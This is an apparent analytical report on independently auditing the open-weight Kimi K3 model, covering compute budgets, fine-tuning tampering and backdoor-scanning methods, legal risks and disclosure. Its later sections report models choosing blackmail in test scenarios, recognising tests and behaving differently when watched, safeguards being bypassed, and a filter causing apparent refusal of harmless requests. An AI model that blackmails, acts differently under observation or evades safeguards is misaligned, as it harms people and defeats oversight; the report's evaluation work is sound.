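A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights are in GPU memory, and the files for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 total 1.56 terabytes. The H200, a widely used NVIDIA data-centre GPU, has 141 GB of memory. A standard server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, so it can't load the model. The vLLM recipe for Kimi K3 recommends two such servers, joined by a fast network.

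Eight of the newer B300s are just enough. NVIDIA's user guide gives its eight-GPU B300 machine 2.3 TB of memory, while its product page gives 2.1 TB. The larger figure, which works out to about 288 GB per GPU, may be the physical memory, since Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) attaches a footnote on physical memory to its own 288 GB figure. The rental company CoreWeave lists 270 GB per GPU, or 2.16 TB per server. An auditor should plan for about 2.1 TB, which leaves roughly half a terabyte for the cache of earlier text and for working memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) also says that the model "can barely fit", and that it requires sixteen GPUs if they are B200s, the GPU below the B300.

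Training takes far more memory than running. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, typically needs 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser keeps. For Kimi K3 that is

2.8 trillion × 16 bytes = 44.8 TB,

or 318 H200s, before counting the intermediate results (activations) that training also has to store. Rules of thumb can be badly wrong here. Spheron, another GPU rental company, puts full fine-tuning at about four times the memory needed to run a model. Applied to Kimi K3's 4-bit files, that gives about 6 TB, a seventh of the real requirement.

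### Total and active parameters

Nearly all of Kimi K3's parameters are in its experts. According to the dimensions in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, an expert with the usual three matrices has about 33 million parameters (3 × 3,584 × 3,072). With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts have 2.72 trillion parameters in total, or 97% of the model.

Each token passes through only 16 experts per layer, so processing it uses 104 billion parameters and takes about 208 billion operations. A dense model of the same total size would need 27 times as many operations. Speed therefore depends largely on the number of parameters used per token.

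The server still has to keep every expert in memory, because the next token may be routed to any of them. It also usually processes many tokens at once. If routing were random, a batch of 128 tokens would use about 90% of the experts in each layer.

The older Kimi K2.6 shows the same split on a smaller scale. ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6* reports that the model has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, so it needs about as much computation per token as a dense 32-billion-parameter model. A 4-bit copy takes at least 0.5 TB of memory and should fit on one H200 server. Full fine-tuning would still take 16 TB, or 114 H200s.

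### What each kind of test needs

The table ranks audit tasks by the access they require. It assumes the auditor rents whole H200 servers at CoreWeave's on-demand price of $65.12 an hour for eight GPUs and keeps Kimi K3's weights in 4 bits wherever possible.

| What the test uses | Examples | Memory for Kimi K3 | H200s | Price per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated text | Benchmarks, jailbreaks, agent tasks | 1.6 TB plus cache | 16, or none through an API | $130 |
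| Internal activations | Backdoor scanners, probes | The same, plus whatever the auditor saves | 16 | $130 |
| Gradients | Automated searches for jailbreaks or triggers | 1.6 TB plus stored activations | 16 to 24 | $130 to $195 |
| Fine-tuning with adapters | Tampering tests, planted test backdoors | About 2.3 TB | 24 | $195, for every run |
| Full fine-tuning | The same tests, changing every weight | 45 TB plus activations | At least 320 | $2,605, for every run |

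The hourly price rises slowly until the last row, but it doesn't include several other costs. An auditor who needs only text can pay a host by the token, but one who needs activations usually has to rent the whole machine, even for a ten-minute experiment.

Activations also take up a lot of space. If the auditor saves one 16-bit vector per layer, each token produces 7,168 × 93 × 2 bytes, or 1.3 MB. A million tokens would produce 1.3 TB, nearly as much as the model itself. Computing the required statistic on the server and saving only that takes much less space.

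Existing methods may also need changes. Microsoft's backdoor scanner uses attention patterns between tokens, but 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers replace the usual attention over all earlier tokens with a fixed-size running summary. The scanner could read such patterns only in the other 24 layers, and nobody knows whether those would be enough.

To compute gradients, the auditor needs training software, because inference engines are designed only to run a model forwards. If the training software can't compute gradients through 4-bit weights, it has to expand them to 16 bits. The weights alone then take 5.6 TB, and the auditor needs about 48 H200s, which together cost $391 an hour.

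The number of training runs multiplies the cost of an audit more than any other factor. TamperBench's eight fine-tuning attacks, with 40 settings each, took 320 training runs per model. If each run took one hour on Kimi K3, all 320 would cost about $63,000 with adapters and $830,000 with full fine-tuning.

### What adapters and quantisation may distort

A LoRA adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to each chosen matrix, as the product of two thin matrices. For one of Kimi K3's expert matrices, a rank-8 correction has 8 × (3,584 + 3,072), or about 53,000 numbers, compared with 11 million in the full matrix. Adapters on every expert would add 13 billion parameters and need about 0.2 TB for training, far less than the 45 TB needed to train all the original weights.

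Adapters appear to be a good substitute for full fine-tuning when removing refusals. Hossain and colleagues measured an average harmfulness score across 21 models of 0.81 after harmful LoRA training and 0.82 after full fine-tuning on harmful data. They don't report this comparison for models above 8 billion parameters.

Auditors have less reason to trust adapters in other tests. Teaching a model a large body of new facts may require more capacity than a small adapter has. Bulut's method for reading weight changes caught most backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning but none planted through adapters. An auditor who calibrates a scanner only with adapter backdoors could therefore misjudge how often it detects the kind an attacker would plant.

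Quantising Kimi K3 to 2 bits per weight would shrink it to about 0.7 TB, small enough for one H200 server, but might change its refusals, rare behaviours and long chains of reasoning. A quantised copy is fine for debugging the harness, but the results in the audit report should come from the original files.

Compression can also erase the effect of fine-tuning. A 4-bit format has only 16 codes, so if the auditor merges a small correction into the weights, rounding may remove much of it. Keeping the correction in a separate 16-bit adapter avoids this.

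Speculative decoding saves time without changing the weights. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. On sixteen GB300s (a B300 variant), the vLLM project measured 118 tokens per second for one user without a draft model and 370 with one, and it says the method loses no accuracy. The draft model comes from a separate company, Inferact, so its files need the same checks as the main download.

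### The size gap

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6 trillion and Kimi K2.6 1 trillion. Researchers used much smaller models to develop most methods that involve the weights.

| Method | Largest model tested | How many times larger Kimi K3 is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI's benchmark and agent tests | 1.6 trillion | 1.8 |
| Removing refusals from Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 2.8 |
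| OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss | 120 billion | 23 |
| TamperBench, one attack | 70 billion | 40 |
| Microsoft's backdoor scanner | 14 billion | 200 |
| TamperBench, all nine attacks | 8 billion | 350 |
| Filtering dangerous text from training data | 6.9 billion | 400 |
| Controlled comparisons of training data | 1.7 billion | 1,600 |
| Bulut's reading of weight changes | 0.27 billion | 10,000 |

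Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion per token, about 1.5 times as many as the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in TamperBench. The number of active parameters is the better basis for comparing the compute needed to run a test, but a scanner that searches the weights has to cover all 2.8 trillion.

Architecture may matter as much as size. The TamperBench models are all dense, so they provide no evidence about how tampering affects a model that sends each token to a few of 896 experts.

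Fine-tuning has removed refusals in models from under 1 billion parameters to about a trillion, so an auditor can reasonably expect it to do the same in Kimi K3. Backdoor detection results are much less certain to carry over to larger models. IARPA's TrojAI programme found that statistical analysis of the weights becomes less effective as models grow, and a scanner's detection rate on a 14-billion-parameter model is weak evidence of its rate on Kimi K3.

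### A budget for one audit

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the few actual cost figures for long agent tests. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported costs for simulated attacks on a corporate network with about 20 hosts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

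| Model | Cost of one 100-million-token run |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 (estimate) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 |

Ten runs cost about $460 for GLM-5.2 and $12 for V4 Pro. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so it warns that real compute costs may vary. The figures also leave out the experts' work in building the network, which probably cost far more than the tokens.

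Kimi K3 would probably cost about as much as GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis lists Moonshot's prices per million tokens as $3.00 for new input, $0.30 for cached input, and $15.00 for output. An agent mostly rereads its own history, so most of its tokens are cached input. If 97% are cached input, 2% are new input, and 1% are output, a run of 100 million tokens would cost about $29 + $6 + $15, or $50.

The next table gives a budget for auditing Kimi K3 on rented machines, using CoreWeave's on-demand prices of $150.40 an hour for eight B300s and $65.12 an hour for eight H200s. The budget assumes the B300 server generates 2,000 tokens per second across many simultaneous requests and a benchmark answer averages 20,000 tokens.

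| Work | Amount | Server time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set-up and calibration | Loading, debugging, reproducing a published score | 24 hours, one B300 server | $3,600 |
| Question benchmarks | GPQA-Diamond 8 times, AIME 32 times | 7 hours, one B300 server | $1,100 |
| Software tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 3 full runs | 13 hours, one B300 server | $2,000 |
| Long cyber tasks | 10 network runs, plus 70 short tasks with 5 attempts each | 24 hours, one B300 server | $3,600 |
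| Fine-tuning sweep | 20 adapter runs of 3 hours | 60 hours, four H200 servers | $15,600 |
| Total | | | $25,900 |

The question benchmarks require 2,544 answers and about 51 million tokens, which take seven hours at the assumed speed. The estimate for the software tasks allows 30,000 generated tokens per attempt, then doubles the time to cover reading code and running tests. Agents generate fewer tokens on the cyber tasks but spend much of their time waiting for tools.

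A full day for set-up is reasonable. When Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 launched, the vLLM project said the model's dependencies were so complicated that only vLLM's prepackaged software images worked. According to the model's recipe, K3 sometimes writes tool calls in a format its own parser doesn't expect, and the recipe suggests checking and retrying them. An auditor who retries calls should report the number of retries, because retrying can raise the score.

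Three hours per fine-tuning run should be enough for a small attack. Hossain and colleagues used only 64 harmful examples for their larger models. Testing each version on the 560 general-knowledge questions they used and a few hundred harmful requests might take 4 million tokens, or about half an hour at 2,000 tokens per second. The rest of the time is for loading, training and saving the model.

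Twenty settings are a small sample for testing one attack. If one setting in ten worked well, an auditor who tried 20 at random would miss every good one 12% of the time. Trying 40 would reduce that to 1.5%. Planting 40 test backdoors to calibrate a scanner would add $31,000. Wages, graders and failed runs are extra, and wages alone could easily exceed the hardware bill.

The total also depends on where the auditor rents. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the late-November market price at $10.85 an hour for a B300 and $6.88 for an H200, which would lower the total to about $19,100. CoreWeave's spot prices would lower it to about $8,600, but the company can take spot machines back at short notice. Older chips can also be cheaper. In July 2026, Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, less than half CoreWeave's price for eight B300s.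 However, Hyperstack sells this service, and the H100s are probably slower.

Renting GPUs has become more expensive. *直击英伟达财报电话会* (王 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese account of Nvidia's November earnings call, reports that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's launch. It also reports that some customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, at up to twice the original price. The earlier training estimates assumed an H100 rate of $2 an hour, which is now low, as EconoTimes gives $2.95.

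王 and 谭 report that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. This favours APIs for any test that needs only text. At Moonshot's prices, the benchmark, software and cyber work in the budget would cost roughly $3,900, compared with $6,700 on the rented server, or $10,300 with set-up. A B300 server would have to generate about 2,800 tokens per second throughout the rental to match the API's output price of $15 per million tokens. An auditor who sends one request at a time would pay far more per token on a private server than through the API.

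### Cheaper ways to test large models

Some companies fine-tune large open models for customers by training adapters and charge by the token, so the auditor doesn't have to assemble a cluster. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, for example, added the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025. In TamperBench, results from LoRA, an adapter method, closely matched those from full fine-tuning, which is fairly good evidence that LoRA tests of refusal removal carry over to full fine-tuning. But a service may restrict the settings or reject harmful training data, so an attack could fail because of the service's rules rather than the model's resistance. The auditor should get permission first and download the adapter, so that others can repeat the test on their own copy of the weights.

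An auditor with time on a shared research cluster can test the original model instead of a substitute whose results may not carry over. But free computing time doesn't guarantee that larger models will be fully tested. Hossain and colleagues ran TamperBench on the Center for AI Safety's cluster and still limited their full tests to models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they list the narrow coverage of larger models as a limitation. Auditors would benefit more from a few reserved weeks on several hundred GPUs after each major release than from a small permanent allocation.

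The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps open models loaded on shared GPUs. Researchers send it short programs that read or change a model's activations, and they get back only the results. Auditors therefore don't have to keep their own server running while it sits idle or save terabytes of activations. The results apply directly to the released weights, provided NDIF runs the same version and number format. The main limitation is which models NDIF hosts. One of the largest it has hosted is Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, a seventh of Kimi K3's size. Auditors who want to plant test backdoors also still need to fine-tune the model.

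Families such as Qwen3 and Llama 3 include several sizes, so an auditor can try every attack on a small model and only the best ones on the largest. This seems to work for tampering. In the three comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, the larger model was about as easy to tamper with as the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, or easier. It works less well for claims about training, because the open-sci-ref experiments showed that a dataset's ranking can change as models grow. Testing a small model also can't reveal a backdoor planted only in the large one. For Kimi K3, its predecessor K2.6 is a weak substitute because it has 384 experts and 61 layers instead of 896 and 93, and its training may also have differed.

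Running a quarter of a benchmark cuts the cost by three quarters but doubles the standard error. For a model that solves 60% of tasks, going from 500 tasks to 125 raises the standard error from 2.2 percentage points to 4.4. The smaller sample is adequate for detecting a 20-point gap but not a three-point one.

An audit can use far fewer tokens and somewhat fewer tasks and still reach the same broad comparisons between models. AISI matched each open-weight model to a closed model of similar ability, using 70 of its 96 short cyber tasks and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The matches stayed the same when it used all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task. Absolute scores may still have changed, so an auditor who wants to know the most a model can do should run at least some tasks with the larger limit.

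Dropping whole benchmarks is riskier than sampling tasks within one. Hossain and colleagues used a single general-knowledge test to detect damage from tampering. When that score fell by at least 10%, scores on each of four other ability tests also fell that much in 79% to 89% of cases. Their measure of harmful answers was less representative and correlated with three other safety tests at only 0.54 to 0.71. An auditor who has to save money should therefore cut ability tests before safety tests.

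## Access, legal risk, independence and the audit report

An auditor with unlimited GPUs still couldn't search Kimi K3's training data, because Moonshot AI hasn't released it. More GPUs also wouldn't stop a company from closing the auditor's account or a developer from releasing weights before anyone has finished testing them.

### Training data that developers keep private

Keeping training data private makes it harder to check for backdoors as well as contamination. If a scanner flags a phrase as a possible trigger, someone with the data can search for it and read the documents that contain it. With the right phrase, this search can easily find 250 poisoned documents among trillions of tokens, which would otherwise be close to impossible.

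Developers may keep training data private because of competitors or copyright claims. They could still run an auditor's searches on their own machines and return only the matches. The auditor could include some passages that are almost certainly in the data, such as well-known Wikipedia articles, and some written that week, which can't be in it. Wrong answers on those would reveal a careless search. A dishonest developer could still leave out part of the data, so this would be weaker evidence than a search of a public dataset.

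### Legal risk for testers

Testing a downloaded copy of a model is legally safer than testing a company's service, because the tester has no account to lose and doesn't touch anyone else's computer. But the licence still matters. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai's model isn't under the very permissive MIT licence, so an auditor should read the model's licence terms before modifying or sharing the weights.

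Most audits also use someone else's API to reach a large model, compare it with closed ones or grade answers. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, AI companies often block safety research by imposing restrictive terms of service or suspending researchers who report flaws. FAR.AI's talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* adds that companies give explicit permission only through selective access programmes, and that researchers outside these programmes fear losing their accounts or job prospects.

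*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that OpenAI revoked the auditor's API key for "prohibitive biological use" during an audit of Kimi K3 in August 2026. Agarwal, of Anzen Research, had been using OpenAI models to answer and grade questions from a public test of hazardous biology knowledge. There was no sign in the logs that OpenAI had interfered with the results before revoking the key. Losing a grader halfway through an audit is a worse problem, because the two halves may no longer be comparable. Auditors could reduce this risk by getting permission first or by grading with an open-weight model on their own machines.

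Two American laws cause much of the concern. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2022, as CyberScoop recounts, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the first law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a test of whether a model lies or gives dangerous advice may not count as security research.

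In 2024 the Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI trustworthiness research from Section 1201. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, thought that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from Section 1201, and that legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with them. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the decision a partial win because the Office also clarified that these research techniques don't violate Section 1201.

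On October 28, 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office proposed renewing every existing Section 1201 exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The exemption for security research, which Blaze and Bellovin petitioned to renew (*Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*), should therefore last until October 2030. The first comments on new exemptions are due on December 7.

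In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called in an open letter for companies to offer a safe harbor, a promise not to punish testers who follow agreed rules, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard version. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them.

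The promise covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls. If Moonshot adopted it, an auditor of Kimi K3 would still have no protection from a separate hosting company or from the company whose model grades the answers. An American tester's protection depends mainly on a prosecution policy that a later administration could withdraw, and on which companies have chosen to make the promise.

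### Testing before the weights come out

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23. The two institutes tested only hacking, and only with some of their tests, which they attribute to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup".

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable closed US models |
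| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Both tests put Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the best closed models, so that ranking is fairly reliable. The individual counts are less precise, since one success in ten runs is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability uses ExploitBench alone, and the institutes give it a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models. The institutes also switched off the closed models' external safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from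 them. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

An assessment done before the weights are released can't include tampering tests unless the developer shares the weights early. The institutes updated their page on August 12, after the weights came out, but it still covers only hacking.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights until August 28. The model card, Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), reports that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", with the ExploitBench score rising from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Concordia AI researcher Gabriel Wagner is not aware of any earlier case in which a Chinese lab publicly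 gave safety as its reason for such a delay.

The two weeks don't seem to have produced strong safeguards, since Anthropic's researchers got past them at least 64% of the time with simple techniques. But a delay can also give defenders time. With the announcement, Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. However weak the model's safeguards are, its users can't exploit flaws that maintainers fix before the weights come out, though two weeks is a short time to fix so many.

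CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, twenty days after the weights were released. A developer could instead give the weights to an outside evaluator and agree not to release them publicly until the evaluator reports or a fixed deadline passes. The deadline would matter to developers because they lose customers to rivals while they wait.

### What disclosure can do after release

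In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, had made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, because people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month and nobody can reliably stop them from using or sharing their copies. Copies of GLM-5.3 also multiplied quickly. By early September, its Hugging Face page listed 410,074 downloads in the past month, 37 quantised versions and 3 fine-tuned ones.

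Reporting a flaw still helps. The developer can replace a faulty file and train the next version differently. Hosting companies can add a filter or switch to another model. Either step probably protects most users of a model as expensive to run as Kimi K3. People with their own copies can act if they hear about the flaw and can tell whether they have the affected files, so a public notice should list the hashes of those files and any known quantised copies.

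Users can easily replace a malicious chat template, but they can't do much about a jailbreak, because a prompt that works on a set of weights will keep working on those weights. The auditor should usually publish the kind of attack and its success rate, and send the exact prompts only to the developer, the main hosts and other teams that want to repeat the test. This makes the finding harder to check, but publishing a hash of the prompt file partly makes up for that by letting a second team confirm that it received the same prompts.

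### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use, so an audit could understate the danger. Agarwal looked for this in Kimi K3, using published scenarios that give a model the chance to blackmail someone, leak documents or commit murder. Agarwal tested the model on Moonshot's service, with reasoning on and Moonshot's filter active, and on Together AI's copy of the official weights, with reasoning off and no external filter.

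Agarwal read 100 transcripts and judged that Kimi K3 explicitly described the situation as a test in every one. In 42 it used the published name of the test, "agentic misalignment", and in 53 it mentioned Anthropic. Kimi K3 had very likely seen descriptions of this test in training, so the result partly reflects contamination and is weaker evidence of whether the model would recognise an unpublished scenario.

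| Model and scenario | Runs in which it mentioned a test | Runs in which it misbehaved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service, blackmail | 69% to 100%, depending on the judge | 4% |
| Kimi K3 on Together AI, blackmail | 91% | 22% to 26% |
| Kimi K3 on Together AI, leaking | 36% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 on Together AI, murder | 98% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, for comparison | 61% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 0% | 13% |
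| DeepSeek V4 Pro, for comparison | 1% | 98% |

Recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Kimi K3 on Together AI mentioned a test in nearly all runs but still chose blackmail in about a quarter. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results might suggest that a model misbehaves when it doesn't notice the test, but GPT-4o never mentioned a test and misbehaved in only 13% of runs. Finding out whether recognition improves behaviour would require comparing runs of the same model, in the same set-up, with and without recognition. Only about nine of the blackmail runs on Together AI lacked it, too few for this comparison. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

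An auditor with only API access can write new, more realistic scenarios. An auditor with the weights can also change the model's internal activations. For example, the auditor can record activations on prompts that look like tests and on ordinary prompts, calculate the average difference, and subtract it while the model runs the scenario. If the model then misbehaves more often, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. As a control, the auditor should subtract a random pattern of the same size in a separate run, because any disturbance might weaken the model's safeguards.

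### Who pays, who chooses the tests and who may publish

Readers usually can't tell how independent an auditor was. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered each of nine topics. Process integrity, which includes how auditors were selected and paid, averaged only 0.15. Only three reports gave any such details, mostly about people hired for comparison with the model.

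Developers who pay for an audit can give the auditor things that nobody else can, such as unreleased weights and details of the training data. They can also pick a friendly auditor, keep bad results private or restrict the review, as OpenAI did when it limited what METR could recommend about its gpt-oss tests. A contract signed before testing can guarantee the auditor's right to publish and let the developer remove only trade secrets and dangerous details.

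Government institutes don't depend on a developer's fees, and they can get unusual access. For the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI had access to closed models without their external safeguards, which a volunteer would be unlikely to get. But governments choose topics that matter to national security, some of their tests are private, and CAISI's duties include promoting American leadership in AI. Working with a second country's institute limits national bias somewhat, though Britain and the United States are close allies.

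Volunteers can study what they like and publish without anyone's permission. Agarwal tested honesty, persuasion and needless refusals, none of which the governments' assessment covered, and published two weeks after the weights came out. But volunteers have less money, can easily lose API access, and may have no colleague to catch their mistakes. Some hope an audit will bring them work or attention.

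For an open-weight model, the most convincing evidence is the same result from two teams with different funders. Neither team needs the developer's consent, so this is much easier to arrange than for a closed model.

### What EU rules require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Under its timetable, the European Commission can fine developers of these models from August 2026. Every developer that offers such a model in the EU must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Because the summary doesn't list individual documents, auditors can't use it to determine whether a benchmark was in the data.

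Developers who publish the weights and basic information under a free and open licence don't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires from others. A licence that restricts use of the model may not qualify. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would reach that threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly as many as Kimi K2 trained on. Developers of systemic-risk models must run adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

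The Act lets developers do this testing themselves, though the Commission can carry out its own evaluation and appoint independent experts. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 agree to use independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one. They also agree not to take legal action against outside evaluators who follow certain rules. The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, so auditors should check the current text.

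Staufer and colleagues compared the rules of six jurisdictions on nine reporting topics, and only the EU's rules addressed all nine. However, they scored a draft of the EU's code, and they gave recommendations the same score as requirements.

### What an audit report should contain

Staufer and colleagues propose that auditors justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their work. They also want auditors to report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed the results. An audit of an open-weight model can be more exact, because other people can run the same files. The table applies such a list to Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3.

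| Item | What to report | What Agarwal reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact version | Hashes of the weights and template; engine version | Hosts, number format and model names, but no hashes |
| Settings | Prompts, sampling, reasoning mode and filters | Reasoning and filters; sampling left at each host's unstated defaults |
| Logs | Every prompt and answer, including failed runs | Public for many runs, but not for Kimi K3's two knowledge tests |
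| Budget | Attempts, tokens, money and staff time | Number of attempts |
| Graders | Models, instructions and error rates | Two models, with one check against 100 hand-read transcripts |
| Conflicts of interest | Who paid, chose the tests and could block publication | Author and organisation, but no funder |
| Review | Who checked the work, and the developer's reply | A request to Moonshot four days before publication, with no reply by then |
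| Untested areas | What the audit left out, and when it will be out of date | Single messages without tools; no date or condition for expiry |

The audit handles settings better than many do, and this exposed a serious source of error. Kimi K3 seemed to refuse 70% of harmless requests through Moonshot's service, but it refused 4% on Together AI's copy. Moonshot's filter had been returning empty answers, and an auditor who used only Moonshot's service would have attributed the refusals to the model.

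But the two set-ups differ in host, reasoning and filter. Agarwal attributes the rise in blackmail from 4% to as much as 26% partly to reasoning, but these runs can't establish that reasoning contributed. A third set-up, with the official weights, reasoning on and no filter, would help separate the causes.

The check on the graders is also incomplete. Agarwal judged that all 100 transcripts mentioned a test, and one grader missed 7 of them while the other missed 27. Because the sample had no negative examples, the check can't measure how often a grader would report recognition that wasn't there.

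Two of Agarwal's numbers need correcting. Agarwal reports that Kimi K3 refused 86.5% of 250 unsafe requests, but 216 refusals would be 86.4% and 217 would be 86.8%. The reported percentage exactly matches 173 out of 200. On the biology test, a filter blocked 757 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1,273 questions, and the model answered 65.1% of the remaining 516 correctly. Agarwal gives an interval of 62.4% to 67.7%, but for 516 questions it should be about 61% to 69%. Neither error changes the main findings, and anyone with complete logs could fix both in minutes. Agarwal describes all the logs as public but elsewhere notes that the question-by-question results for Kimi K3's knowledge tests are missing.

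None of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined stated when its findings would stop applying. Results stay valid for the exact files tested, which can be identified by their hash, but comparisons with other models soon become outdated. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 compared it with GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open-weight model for hacking at the time. Three weeks later, GLM-5.3 outscored both on ExploitBench.

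Full reporting takes time that small teams may not have. If they have to choose, they should publish the hashes, settings and logs first, because other people can use these to check the scores and regrade the answers. They should also disclose who paid for the audit, which takes one sentence and which only the auditor can do. Anything unknown should be left visibly blank rather than estimated, as in the evaluation records that EvalEval compiles for thousands of models, where a blank means "not reported".
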